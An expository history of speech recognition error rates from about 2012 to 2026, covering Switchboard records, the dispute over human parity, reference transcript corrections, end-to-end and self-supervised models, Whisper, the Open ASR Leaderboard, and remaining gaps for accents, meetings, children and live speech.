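All five baselines used discriminative training. The networks cut errors by 16% to 32% where the GMM did not adapt to the speaker and by 7% to 9% where it did. This fits the pattern in the Switchboard experiments, though the tasks differ in other ways too. Google made its YouTube network smaller than usual to save computation, because the task had 17,552 triphone states. IBM's training set was small, but more data did not widen the gap in a related IBM experiment, in which a network supplied features to a GMM. The improvement on broadcast news was 7% with 50 hours of speech and 3% with 430 hours.

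Combining the network's results with the GMM's lowered the error rate on Google Voice Input a little further, to 11.8%, and a similar combination lowered the YouTube error rate by about one percentage point.

Deep networks generally improved much more on matched GMM systems than on the best ones, but Google Voice Input was the exception. There the network made 23% fewer errors than Google's full GMM system for the task, which had been trained on much more data. People dictating a search or a short message speak for only a few seconds and expect an immediate answer, which leaves little speech to adapt to and no time for the repeated passes that had kept GMM systems competitive on telephone calls. A deep network could run fast enough. Hinton and colleagues report that storing the weights with less precision, and using processor instructions suited to them, cut the computing time for one second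 of speech from 1.6 seconds to 0.21 without losing accuracy. Voice search users could therefore get a large improvement while the best laboratory transcripts of telephone calls had hardly changed.

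## 2012 to 2017: the fall on Switchboard and the claims of human parity

After the first deep networks, the lowest error rate on the Switchboard part of Hub5'00, a test of transcribing telephone calls, fell from 12.6% to 5.1% between 2013 and 2017. The fall came from many separate additions to the systems. Microsoft announced that its system had matched professional transcribers, but IBM hired its own transcribers and disagreed. Much of the dispute was about how carefully the human transcribers had worked.

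### The record on Hub5'00

Saon, Kuo and colleagues (2015), in *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System*, list the earlier results with deep networks. The lowest from outside IBM was 12.6%, which a group under Karel Veselý had reached in 2013. IBM and Microsoft set the main records after that:

| Date | Laboratory | Hours of training speech | Switchboard part | CallHome part |
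|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Veselý's group | About 300 | 12.6% | 24.1% |
| 2014 | IBM | About 300 | 10.4% | 19.1% |
| 2015 | IBM | 1,975 | 8.0% | 14.1% |
| April 2016 | IBM | About 2,000 | 6.6% | 12.2% |
| September 2016 | Microsoft | About 2,000 | 6.2% | – |
| October 2016 | Microsoft | About 2,000 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Early 2017 | IBM | 1,975 | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| August 2017 | Microsoft | About 2,000 | 5.1% | – |
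| 2020 | IBM | About 2,000 | 4.7% | 7.8% |
| 2021 | IBM | About 2,000 | 4.3% | 6.8% |

From 2013 to 2017, the error rate on the Switchboard part fell by 60%, or about 20% a year. The fall is 68% if measured from the 16.1% error rate of Microsoft's 2011 network. The largest drop in the table is IBM's 23% in 2015. After April 2016, each record cut the error rate by only 5% to 7%, but the records came every few months and together lowered it by another 23% in 16 months.

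### IBM's 2015 system, part by part

IBM's 2015 system still had HMM states, a pronunciation dictionary and a GMM recognizer that labelled the training frames, but it used more networks and more kinds of them. One was an ordinary deep network like Microsoft's. The second, a convolutional network, treated the sound as a picture of energy by time and frequency and moved the same small pattern detectors across it, so a pattern learned at one frequency could also match a voice that was slightly higher or lower. The third, a recurrent network, went through the neighboring frames one step at a time and fed its result at each step into the next.

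| System | Switchboard part | CallHome part |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network alone | 10.4% | 17.9% |
| Ordinary deep network alone | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Recurrent network alone | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| Recurrent and convolutional networks, scores averaged | 9.4% | 16.1% |
| The same two networks, joined and retrained as one | 9.3% | 15.6% |
| Larger n-gram language model | 8.8% | 15.3% |
| Language model based on word classes added | 8.4% | 14.3% |
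| Neural language model added | 8.0% | 14.1% |

The language models cut the error rate from 9.3% to 8.0%, a relative reduction of 14%, and Saon and colleagues rank them as the most important improvement. The largest gain of 2015 therefore came from outside the acoustic model, the component that deep networks had first replaced. The new n-gram model, which held 37 million word sequences instead of 4 million, brought the error rate down by 0.5 points, although 0.1 or 0.2 of that came from a wider search by the decoder. The neural model learns which words are used in similar ways, so it can give a sensible probability to a sequence that was not in its training data.

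The table's first three rows already include two other gains. IBM trained each network frame by frame, then trained it again to score whole correct sentences above their competitors, as laboratories had long done with GMMs. This second stage cut the ordinary network's error rate from 11.7% to 10.3%. More training speech also helped. A similar network trained on only 262 hours had an error rate of 11.9%, so about seven and a half times as much speech cut errors by up to 13%. IBM's GMM systems had gained roughly half as much from a sixfold increase in recorded speech, excluding the benefit to the language model.

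The networks could also use more detailed targets. IBM's Gaussian mixtures had stopped improving at about 10,000 tied states, but the ordinary network was most accurate with 32,000, probably because its outputs share the layers below them, so each output needs less training speech.

### From 8.0% to 5.1%

In 2016, Saon, Sercu and colleagues replaced the networks with stronger ones in *The IBM 2016 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System*. The new networks included a ten-layer convolutional network, of a type that had done well in image recognition, and a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which is a recurrent network with gates that control how long it retains information. With the same small language model as the year before, the error rate fell from 9.3% to 8.6%. Better language models then lowered it to 6.6%, a gain of 2.0 points compared with 1.3 in 2015. Half of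 the year's 1.4-point improvement therefore came from the acoustic model and half from the language model. Combining networks was already yielding less, as adding a third network to the best pair made no difference on the Switchboard part and lowered the error rate by only 0.2 points on CallHome.

Microsoft's system of September 2016, which Xiong, Droppo and colleagues describe in *The Microsoft 2016 Conversational Speech Recognition System*, had an error rate of 6.2%, and its best single network had 6.9%. A month later the group lowered the record to 5.8% and published the result as *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016). One of its convolutional networks scored 8.6% with an n-gram language model. LSTM language models, some of which read the sentence backwards, brought that to 6.6%, and a vote among many recognizers brought it to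 5.8%. Several changes to the acoustic models were worth 5% to 10% each:

- a list of 100 numbers that summarizes the speaker's voice, as extra input (5% to 8%)
- training against competing sentences (7% to 10%)
- a penalty that makes neighboring units in a layer behave alike (5% to 10%)

Microsoft had also found a way to usefully divide a network's training among servers, which Seide's team could not do in 2011. The servers sent each other only one bit for each correction to a weight and added the rounding error to the next correction. This cut the traffic between them 32-fold, and training on 2,000 hours of speech took one to three weeks instead of months.

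By 2017 individual improvements were small. In *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2017) enlarged the vocabulary from 30,500 to 165,000 words, which lowered the error rate on their development calls from 9.90% to 9.78%. A language model that used all of the preceding conversation lowered the test error from 6.8% to 6.7%. Together with a new type of network and a more elaborate vote, changes like these lowered the error rate by 12%, from 5.8% to 5.1%.

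### More speech or better methods

The jump from 300 to 2,000 hours of training speech comes in the middle of the record, so it could account for much of the decline. Microsoft tested the same convolutional network, with LSTM language models, after training on each amount. Its error rate on Switchboard was 7.7% with 300 hours and 6.6% with 2,000, a reduction of 14%. On CallHome the rate fell from 17.0% to 12.5%, a reduction of 26%.

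IBM later achieved lower error rates with better methods and without the extra recordings. Tüske, Saon and colleagues (2020), in *Single headed attention based sequence-to-sequence model*, replaced the HMM and the pronunciation dictionary with a single network that turned sound into text piece by piece. At each step, it calculated which part of the recording mattered for the next piece. Trained on 300 hours, it reached 6.4%. A year later, Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury (2021), in *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition*, combined three such networks and reached 5.0% on Switchboard and 10.0% on CallHome. Both error rates are lower than those of IBM's 2017 system, which was trained on almost seven times as much speech.

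Microsoft's 2011 network had trained on essentially the same 300 hours and had an error rate of 16.1%. Better methods therefore cut the error by 69% in ten years with no new recordings, although the later language models learned from more text. More speech still helped at every stage. The IBM group concluded in 2020 that "nothing is more useful than more data", because training on 2,000 hours cut its network's error from 6.4% to 4.7% on Switchboard and from 12.5% to 7.8% on CallHome. But the Switchboard gain was a one-time cut of about a quarter, and better methods contributed more over the decade.

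### How many errors people make

A person's transcript of a telephone call also differs from the reference transcript. Xiong and colleagues point out that a "human error rate" is the disagreement between two human transcripts, one of which happens to be the reference. The rate therefore depends on the calls, how long the transcribers spend and what they are allowed to hear.

For years, researchers cited a human error rate of 4% on Switchboard calls from Lippmann (1997), *Speech recognition by machines and humans*. Court reporters and temporary employees had transcribed the calls, and linguists and speech scientists then checked more than 14,000 of the words, listening repeatedly and voting as a group on the difficult passages. A good recognizer at the time got 43% of words wrong. Lippmann credits the 4% figure to a colleague, and Stolcke and Droppo (2017), in *Comparing Human and Machine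 Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, could trace it only to a "personal communication". They also cite a Linguistic Data Consortium comparison of transcripts of the RT03S calls, in which very careful transcribers disagreed on 4.1% to 4.5% of words and transcribers working quickly disagreed on 9.6%.

Neither estimate used Hub5'00, so Microsoft and IBM each measured people on the same calls as their machines:

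| | Microsoft, 2016 | IBM, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribers | A commercial supplier's regular staff, who did not know about the experiment | Three people selected for past quality and trained in the reference transcripts' conventions |
| Checking | One second listener | A fourth, senior transcriber |
| What they heard | Separate short segments | The whole conversation |
| Figure reported | The supplier's normal output | The best of the three transcribers |
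| Switchboard part | 5.9% | 5.1% |
| CallHome part | 11.3% | 6.8% |

*English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) describes IBM's experiment. Its transcribers spent 12 to 14 hours on each hour of speech before the senior transcriber began. The extra effort made little difference on Switchboard but removed 40% of the errors on CallHome. Stolcke and Droppo suggest that context explains the difference. Friends and relatives mention people and events without explaining them, and a transcriber who hears the whole call can get used to the voices and names.

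Choosing the best of three transcribers also lowers IBM's figure a little. After checking, the three had error rates of 5.6%, 5.1% and 5.2% on Switchboard, averaging 5.3%. They averaged 7.4% on CallHome.

### The argument over parity

Microsoft based its claim on word error rates of 5.8% for the machine and 5.9% for people on Switchboard, and 11.0% and 11.3% on CallHome. The Switchboard gap is about 20 words in 21,000, and Stolcke and Droppo found no statistically significant difference between the machine and people there. The evidence supports a tie with ordinary commercial transcription, but it doesn't show that machines transcribed as well as a careful person could. Microsoft's group accepted much of this in the journal version, which it retitled *Towards Human Parity*, and presented the human error rate as one point on a range that depends on how much effort transcribers make.

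IBM rejected the claim of human parity. Its own system had an error rate of 5.5% on the Switchboard part, which was better than one of its three transcribers and worse than the other two. On CallHome the system's error rate was 10.3%, while even the least accurate transcriber had a rate of 8.7% before any checking. Saon and colleagues called parity on CallHome "a distant dream". Four years later, IBM's networks reached 6.8% on CallHome, the same error rate as its best transcriber.

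Microsoft's system and the human transcribers also made different kinds of mistakes, even when their total error rates were equal. On CallHome, the system substituted a wrong word for 6.5% of the reference words and left out 3.3%. The transcribers got 4.1% wrong and left out 6.5%, and the word they omitted most often was "I". Someone reading for meaning would probably prefer the human transcript. But when visitors to Microsoft's stand at a 2017 conference saw both transcripts of an utterance beside the reference and guessed which was human, they were right in 188 of 353 trials, or 53%, which is not significantly better than chance.

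The totals also depend on the scoring. In *Revisiting Parity of Human vs. Machine Conversational Speech Transcription*, Mansfield, Ng and colleagues (2021) rescored the same Microsoft transcripts using their own rules for matching spellings and counting a contraction such as "I'm" as one word. On the Switchboard part, the error rate was 7.0% for the human transcripts and 6.9% for the machine's. The two rates were still nearly equal, but both had risen by about a percentage point, which is more than the record error rate fell between October 2016 and August 2017.

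That August, Microsoft reached a 5.1% error rate, which also matched IBM's human figure, but only on the Switchboard part. Microsoft announced a new milestone and in the same post listed noisy rooms, distant microphones and accented speech among the problems still to solve.

### Familiar voices and other tests

IBM's other objection was that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers also appear in the training recordings, some in as many as eight conversations. Microsoft's team had noticed this overlap in 2011. Saon and colleagues wrote that their networks were very good at memorizing speech patterns from training. Stolcke and Droppo checked for this effect using the four speakers absent from the training recordings. The machine's average error rate was 7.5% on those four and 5.9% on the rest. But the human transcribers, who had not trained on anybody's voice, averaged 7.7% and 6.0%, so the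 four were apparently just harder to understand. The human comparison is a good control, though four speakers are too few to rule out a moderate advantage from familiar voices.

Other test sets give better evidence. IBM ran its 2017 system on calls that hardly anyone had used for a decade, including two tests on which its 2004 system had set the standard. The figures for 2021 and most of those for people come from Tüske and colleagues:

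| Test | IBM, 2004 | IBM, 2017 | IBM, 2021 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub5'00, Switchboard part | – | 5.5% | 4.3% | 5.1% |
| Hub5'00, CallHome part | – | 10.3% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| 2002 evaluation | – | 8.3% | 6.3% | 6.0% |
| RT03S, telephone section | 16.1% | 8.0% | About 6.6% | 4.5% |
| 2004 evaluation | 15.2% | 7.7% | 5.2% | 4.7% |

The machine beat people on only one of the five tests, the one everybody had been tuning for. Saon and colleagues considered the average across their test sets, about 8%, the more realistic error rate for 2017. In 2021, Tüske and colleagues attributed their result on the Switchboard part to the shared speakers, to decoder settings they had chosen on the test, and possibly to an overestimate of the human error rate.

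The same table gives a more cautious measure of the whole advance. IBM's error rate on RT03S fell by half between 2004 and 2017, to 8.0%, rather than by two thirds. Most of the difference comes from the starting point. Accounts of deep learning usually start from Microsoft's best Gaussian-mixture system, which had an error rate of about 22%, and the fall from there to 8.0% is 64%.

### The 2022 rescoring and the error floor

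By 2021 the record was so low that mistakes in the reference transcript mattered as much as mistakes by the recognizer. Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, paid a linguist to check the Switchboard part of Hub5'00 against the recordings. Most of the corrections concerned contractions. The program that prepared the official reference had turned every "I'm" into "I am", and the linguist restored whichever form the speaker had used. The group then scored the output of IBM's 2021 system again, along with that of several commercial services:

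| Scoring | IBM research system, 2021 | Microsoft's commercial service |
|---|---|---|
| Official reference and rules | 4.63% | 8.62% |
| NIST's 2004 rules for equivalent words | 4.39% | 7.95% |
| Corrected reference | 2.72% | 6.08% |
| Either form of a contraction accepted | 2.63% | 5.79% |
| Hesitations and "uh-huh" not counted | 2.37% | 4.54% |
| Each speaker's side scored as one piece | 2.30% | 4.50% |

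Half of the research system's measured errors disappeared, and correcting the reference transcript alone removed more than a third. Some of the other errors that disappeared were real mistakes, such as a missed "uh-huh", that the new scoring rules no longer counted.

Two paid transcription services scored 4.8% and 4.3% under the same rules, so the machine now made about half as many errors as they did. Omissions don't explain the gap, because the machine got 98.1% of the words it wrote down right, compared with 97.5% for the better service. The linguist who corrected the reference had consulted the human transcripts but none of the machines', which if anything helped the people. But the IBM system still benefited from familiar speakers and from tuning on this test, and the services worked less carefully than IBM's transcribers had in 2017. The result is strong evidence that the machine beat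 commercial transcription on these calls, but weaker evidence that it could beat people at their best.

Under the old scoring, about two points of the measured error came from the scoring itself, and no better recognizer could have removed them. If this was true of every system, the fall from 12.6% in 2013 to 5.1% in 2017 becomes a fall from 10.6% to 3.1%, a relative reduction of 71% instead of 60%. The fall from 5.1% to 4.3% over the next four years becomes a relative reduction of 26% instead of 16%. Progress on this test did slow after 2017, but less than the published figures suggest. The calculation is rough, because the rescoring took between 2.7 and 4.7 points off the commercial systems' error rates, and the correction for older systems may have been different again.

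The 2.3% figure also cannot go on the same chart line as the earlier records. A chart that listed it as the record for 2022 would show the error rate falling by almost half in a year, even though the recognizer had not changed.

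## 2017 to 2026: newer tests, larger training sets and speech outside the benchmarks

After 2017, laboratories stopped competing mainly on Switchboard. Machines had matched ordinary transcribers there, and mistakes in the reference transcript made up a growing share of the remaining errors. The new standard was LibriSpeech, a free collection of about 1,000 hours of volunteers reading audiobooks. Its two main test sets are "clean", with readers on whom an earlier recognizer had made fewer errors, and "other", with readers on whom it had made more. The best error rates on the clean set fell below 2% by 2020. Recognizers also became much better at transcribing speech unlike anything in their training recordings, but LibriSpeech results barely reflect that improvement.

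### From sound to text in one network

The hybrid recognizers of 2011 to 2017 needed an HMM, a pronunciation dictionary and an older recognizer that labeled every training frame. End-to-end recognition replaces all of these with one network that learns directly from recordings and their transcripts. This is difficult because a second of speech has 100 frames but perhaps 15 letters, and nobody has marked where each letter begins.

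One solution, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), dates from 2006. At each frame, the network gives a probability to every letter and to an extra "blank" symbol. A fixed rule then merges repeated letters and deletes the blanks, so "cc_aa_t" and "c_a_tt_" both become "cat". The probability of a transcript is a sum over all the strings of symbols that reduce to it:

P(text | sound) = Σ P(s₁ | sound) × P(s₂ | sound) × … × P(sₙ | sound)

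Here s₁ to sₙ are the symbols for the n frames. Training raises this sum for the correct transcript, so nobody has to supply the timing. But CTC treats the symbols as independent of each other once the sound is known, so it has no direct way to use the letters it has already output. Other designs feed the earlier output back into the network. A transducer can do this while the person is still speaking, whereas an attention-based network, such as IBM's from 2020, usually processes the whole recording first.

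Early end-to-end systems needed a lot of transcribed speech. Baidu's Deep Speech 2, which Amodei and colleagues described in 2015, trained on about 12,000 hours and had a WER of 5.3% on LibriSpeech's "clean" test set and 13.3% on its "other" set. Paid online transcribers had 5.8% and 12.7%. In 2019 Park and colleagues at Google reached 2.5% and 5.8% using only LibriSpeech's 960 hours of training speech. The best hybrid system until then had 7.5% on the "other" set. The Google team's method, SpecAugment, blanks out random bands of time and frequency in each training recording, so the network cannot depend on any one of them.

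Hybrid systems lasted longer on difficult recordings. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (Cornell, Boeddeker and colleagues, 2025) reviews the CHiME challenges, a series of contests in transcribing noisy or distant speech. Hybrids were still prevalent in the earlier contests, and most entrants didn't use end-to-end systems until the seventh and eighth, in 2023 and 2024. By then entrants could start from large networks that others had already trained, so they needed much less transcribed speech of their own.

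### Learning from audio without transcripts

One of those networks was wav2vec 2.0, which Baevski and colleagues at Facebook published in 2020. It learns mostly from recordings that nobody has transcribed:

1. Convolutional layers turn the raw waveform into a list of numbers for every 20 milliseconds.
2. The training program hides about half of these lists. A transformer, a network in which every position can draw on every other, then produces a prediction c for each hidden position from the sound around it.
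3. The program compares c with the sound unit q that was really there and with 100 wrong units from elsewhere in the same recording.
4. After this pretraining, engineers add an output layer and train the network with CTC on transcribed speech.

In the third step, training reduces

loss = −log [ exp(sim(c, q) / κ) / Σ exp(sim(c, q′) / κ) ]

where sim measures how similar two lists of numbers are, κ is a constant, and the sum runs over all 101 candidates. The loss is small only if the prediction is closer to the true unit than to the wrong ones. To achieve that, the network has to learn which sounds tend to occur together, and it can do so without knowing how anyone spells them.

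A model pretrained on 53,000 hours of unlabeled audiobooks and then trained on ten minutes of transcribed speech reached error rates of 4.8% and 8.2% on the two LibriSpeech test sets, with help from a separate language model. Deep Speech 2 had higher error rates on both, despite training on 12,000 hours of transcribed speech. As Hinton and colleagues had expected in 2012, pretraining without labels helped greatly where labeled speech was scarce.

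### Training on 680,000 hours from the internet

OpenAI's Whisper, which Radford and colleagues described in 2022, marked a return to training on transcribed audio, but the team did not check each transcript. They collected 680,000 hours of audio that already had transcripts online, an approach they call weak supervision because many of the transcripts are loose or wrong. They filtered out captions that looked like the output of other recognizers so that Whisper would not learn those systems' mistakes. The network takes in 30 seconds of sound at a time and writes punctuated text.

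| System | Training speech | LibriSpeech clean | LibriSpeech other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Speech 2, 2015 | 12,000 hours, transcribed | 5.3% | 13.3% |
| SpecAugment, 2019 | 960 hours, transcribed | 2.5% | 5.8% |
| wav2vec 2.0, 2020 | 53,000 hours unlabeled, 10 minutes transcribed | 4.8% | 8.2% |
| wav2vec 2.0, 2020 | 53,000 hours unlabeled, 960 transcribed | 1.8% | 3.3% |
| Whisper large-v2, 2022 | 680,000 hours, weakly labeled | 2.7% | 5.2% |

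Whisper did not set a record on LibriSpeech. Peñaloza's *Analysis of Progress in Speech Recognition Models* collects results from papers published from 2016 to 2023. The lowest LibriSpeech error rates it lists are 1.3% on the "clean" set and 2.5% on the "other" set.

Whisper's advantage was on unfamiliar speech. Radford and colleagues compared it with a wav2vec 2.0 network that had learned to transcribe from LibriSpeech alone. Both had an error rate of 2.7% on LibriSpeech's clean test set. On 13 other English test sets, the wav2vec network averaged 29.3% and Whisper 12.8%. On dinner-party conversation, the wav2vec network's error rate was 65.8% and Whisper's was 25.5%. The LibriSpeech scores alone would not have shown this difference.

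The older record-setting systems still made fewer errors on the tests they were built for. Whisper's error rate on Switchboard was 13.8%, while IBM's 2017 system, trained on the same kind of calls, had reached 5.5%. The scoring rules differ, but not by enough to explain the gap. Whisper was a general recognizer that people could use without collecting any speech of their own, and its error rate on any one test was a poor measure of that usefulness.

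### The best systems of 2026

No single test could show how well a general recognizer performs, so researchers began to average results from several. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public ranking that the AI company Hugging Face runs with outside contributors. In March 2026 the ranking compared 86 systems. Its main English score is the average WER on eight test sets of short clips, which include audiobooks, meetings, company earnings calls and European Parliament speeches. Separate rankings cover long recordings and speech in German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese.

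| System, March 2026 | Short English clips | Long English recordings | Five other languages | Seconds of speech transcribed per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 5.42% | 9.73% | 3.83% | 525 |
| NVIDIA Canary Qwen 2.5B | 5.63% | 11.2% | – | 418 |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 5.83% | 7.32% | 2.67% | – |
| Microsoft Phi-4 Multimodal | 6.02% | – | 4.41% | 151 |
| NVIDIA Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 | 6.32% | 10.7% | 4.81% | 3,330 |
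| OpenAI Whisper large-v3 | 7.44% | 11.2% | 4.81% | 146 |

The speeds are for short English clips on one graphics processor. Most of the leading English systems combine a conformer (a transformer with added convolutional layers) and a second network that writes the text. In several, the second network is a large language model already trained on huge collections of text. Microsoft's Phi-4, a general model that also handles written questions and images, has an error rate only 0.6 points above the best specialist's. CTC systems and a fast type of transducer give up some accuracy for speed.

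Error rates kept falling during the year. *Cohere's Free Transcribe 2 Beats Whisper and Tops the Open Speech Leaderboard* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Cohere's next model, Transcribe 2, reached 4.39% in December, when its predecessor scored 6.26%, a reduction of about 30%. The predecessor had averaged 5.42% in March. The leaderboard had added recordings since then, which probably explains the rise, so comparing the December score with the March one would understate the improvement. On a different index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the Chinese company StepFun took first place in September with 1.7%, down from 4.7% for its previous model, according to *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot* (24/7 Wall St., 2026).

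Some benchmark scores overstate how well the systems recognize speech. In *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, Lebryk, Bezzam and colleagues (2026) tested 11 open models on recordings whose official transcripts were wrong. In one clip from the European Parliament, the speaker begins "Thank you, Mr. President", but the transcript leaves out "Thank you". Six of the 11 models left it out too. Only one model left it out when the researchers used a synthetic copy of a different parliamentary speaker's voice to say the same sentence. With a generic synthetic voice, all 11 transcribed the words correctly.

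The team then silenced the numbers in LibriSpeech recordings, and some of the highest-scoring models still wrote the missing number in 30% to 40% of cases. Several of the models did this less often on newly recorded audiobooks, so they weren't only guessing from context and had apparently learned to recognize LibriSpeech by its sound.

On the parliamentary test, Lebryk and colleagues flagged likely mistakes in about 3% of the words in the official transcripts. If they are right, a perfect transcript would have an error rate of about 3%, and a model could score below that only by reproducing mistakes. Hugging Face had already responded to this problem in May 2026 by adding recordings that developers cannot download. But the default average still used only the public recordings, according to Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026).

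### Hannun's list

In October 2017, Awni Hannun, who had helped build Deep Speech 2, published a list of what recognizers still could not do. Hannun's *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* (2017) compared the claims of human parity to judging a self-driving car after a test in one town on a sunny day without traffic. The list had six parts: accents and noise, errors of meaning, several people talking into one microphone, variation in rooms, equipment and speakers' ages, use of context, and the delay and cost of running the best systems. (Hannun followed it in 2021 with dated forecasts.)

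Hannun doubted that more training data would solve the problem of accents by itself. A good recognizer for American English alone needed more than 5,000 hours of transcribed speech, and nobody could pay for that in every dialect. Whisper's developers avoided this cost by using existing transcripts for more than 100 times as much speech. This helped with some problems more than others.

### Accents

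*Connecting the Dots*, by Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, tests the common assumption that larger models will close the gap between accents. The researchers ran 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025, from Mozilla's DeepSpeech to Meta's Omnilingual ASR, on eight sets of recordings that none of the developers had used in their own evaluations. For each set, they measured the difference in error rate between the accent with the highest average error rate and a standard accent, either mainstream American or southern British.

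The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 points for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince* in English. It shrank significantly over time on only two of the eight sets. On one of those, the model that did best with Vietnamese speakers still had a gap of 10 points. On the other, the gap grew back with the latest releases to its four-year average of about 9 points.

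New systems were also sometimes much worse than older ones. On one set of simple sentences, Meta's MMS had an error rate 65 points higher than an earlier version of Whisper for English speakers whose first language is Nkore, from Uganda. On all eight test sets, such increases were larger on average for the minority accent than for the standard one, and the difference was statistically significant on six. The researchers blame the choice of tests. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the developers' own reports took accents into account at all, so a developer could make a system worse for these speakers without noticing.

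The study measures whether a typical new release narrows the gap, not whether the best available system does. For example, Meta built MMS to cover more than 1,000 languages, and people who got poor results from it could keep using Whisper. With only 16 systems, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant, so the test could also miss a slow improvement. A gap in percentage points can also persist while error rates fall for everyone. Still, a gap of 10 points for scripted sentences in a quiet room is larger than the average error rate of the leading systems, and it is hard to see in a leaderboard average. Hugging Face has started to add more varieties of English to its leaderboard, including Egyptian and Nigerian English (Bezzam, 2026, *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard*).

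### Distance, noise and several voices

Meetings combine most of the other problems on Hannun's list. The microphone is across the room, the room echoes, and people interrupt each other. A 2025 lecture, *Single- and Multi-Channel Speech Enhancement and Separation for Far-Field Conversation Recognition*, reports error rates above 35% for meetings, compared with under 3% for clean speech. It also reports that two or more people are talking at once for over 15% of a typical meeting.

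A meeting transcript also has to record who said what. The usual score for this counts a word as an error if the system assigns it to the wrong person. Cornell and colleagues report that when systems weren't told in advance who was speaking when, the best still had error rates above about 20% by this measure on AMI, a collection of office meetings from 2005. On newer office recordings from the 2024 contest, the best error rate was about 11%. Systems first have to count the speakers, and a wrong count causes more errors later. Every team still separated overlapping voices with an older technique, guided source separation, because newer neural methods were unreliable when the room or the microphones changed.

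Many standard tests avoid these difficulties by supplying recordings already cut into single utterances, each from one speaker. In June 2026, Treble Technologies, an acoustics company, and Hugging Face launched a ranking for speech recorded at a distance. It places 2,000 clean recordings in 14 simulated rooms, from bathrooms to restaurants, at three levels of background noise. *FFASR Leaderboard*, a summary of the project, reports that error rates with the loudest noise are consistently several times higher than for the same speech recorded close up. The ranking did not yet test transcription of several people at once. Of Hannun's complaints, the one about single microphones and multiple speakers therefore still applies most, although error rates on such recordings have fallen a long way.

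### Children and languages with little data

Young children are harder for recognizers to transcribe than almost any adult group. Their voices are higher, and they change words, saying "nana" for "banana" or "pasketti" for "spaghetti". DrivenData's *Speech Recognition for Early Learning* reports that in June 2025, Whisper and a version of it adapted to children got 40% to 76% of words wrong for children under six. The leading systems got 6% to 7% of words wrong on adult speech.

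With money from the Gates Foundation, DrivenData collected transcribed recordings of children and ran a public competition. It then adapted an existing model for adult speech, using 372 hours of speech from more than 3,600 children, a tiny amount by 2026 standards. The adapted model's error rate was 31% at ages three and four, 11% at five to seven and 10% at eight to eleven, roughly half that of the best open alternatives. Much of the earlier gap persisted because nobody had gathered the data, though the error rate for the youngest children suggests that data is not the only obstacle.

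Radford and colleagues found that Whisper's error rate in a language halved for every 16-fold increase in the amount of training speech in that language. At that rate, a language with 10 hours of training speech would need about 2,560 hours to cut its error rate to a quarter. The trend comes from comparing languages, so other differences between them may contribute, but it helps explain why recognizers do much worse in Swahili than in English.

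Language coverage has grown faster than accuracy. Whisper handles 99 languages, and Meta's Omnilingual ASR, which builds on wav2vec 2.0, handles more than 1,600. Srivastav and colleagues find that models covering more languages are usually less accurate in English, where Meta's model ranked 53rd. Their multilingual ranking covers only five large European languages, so it doesn't measure how well such a model works for the other 1,600 or so.

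### Meaning, context, delay and cost

Hannun wanted researchers to count misunderstandings as well as wrong words. Dropping "up" from "let's meet up Tuesday" does no harm, but changing "Tuesday" to "today" does. Voice Code Bench, which tests for something similar, joined the Open ASR Leaderboard on December 2, 2026. It contains 300 workplace recordings with 1,482 exact values, such as phone numbers and file names (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026, *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard*). Whisper large-v3 and NVIDIA's Parakeet both had a WER of about 10%, but Whisper preserved 87% of the values and Parakeet 79%.

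Progress in using context is harder to measure. People use the topic, the speaker's identity and lip movements to understand speech, while recognizers in 2017 used little more than a phone's contact list or location. Recognizers built on language models can now accept written instructions, and NVIDIA (2026) advertises its Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe as a model that users can "prompt and adapt". The main leaderboards do not separately score how much such instructions help.

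Efficiency has improved more than anything else on the list. Hannun pointed out that nobody could deploy the record systems of 2017, because they combined many networks, several of which had to wait for the end of the sentence. In 2004 the BBN and LIMSI system needed about 18 hours of computing for each hour of speech. Parakeet transcribes an hour in about a second on one graphics processor, with a lower average error rate than Whisper. *Rumble-2-Flash* ('t Hart, 2026) reports that a smaller model covering more than 40 languages takes about half a second.

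Reducing delay still lowers accuracy, because a system that must write words immediately cannot use the sounds that follow. One model from November 2026 had an error rate of 5.76% when it received speech in pieces of 160 milliseconds, according to EconoTimes' *Researchers Report 5.76% Error Score for Confucius4-R2T2* (2026). The model it was built from had an error rate of 21.01% under the same conditions. Good accuracy on complete recordings therefore does not carry over to live speech without further training.

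### When people began to use it

Companies released speech recognition products before error rates on conversation had fallen. Dragon's dictation software went on sale in 1997, long before any recognizer could transcribe a telephone call well. Google offered voice search on the iPhone in 2008 and Apple launched Siri in 2011, before deep networks had reached most consumer products. Users of these products were close to the microphone, wanted the machine to understand them, and either said something short or had trained the program to their own voice, a combination the telephone tests lacked.

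For open-ended speech, products came later than the research results. Inscribe's *Apple's New Speech API vs Whisper* (2026), a test by a company that sells a transcription app, found that Apple's older built-in recognizer had an error rate of 9.02% on LibriSpeech's clean set. That is higher than any of the 57 research results from 2016 to 2023 that Peñaloza collected for the same test. Its replacement, which arrived with iOS 26, had an error rate of 2.12%, which research systems had reached by about 2020. These figures suggest a delay of five years or more, but that is probably near the upper end. Inscribe ran both recognizers entirely on an Apple computer, while the old one could also send recordings to Apple's servers, which may have given better results.

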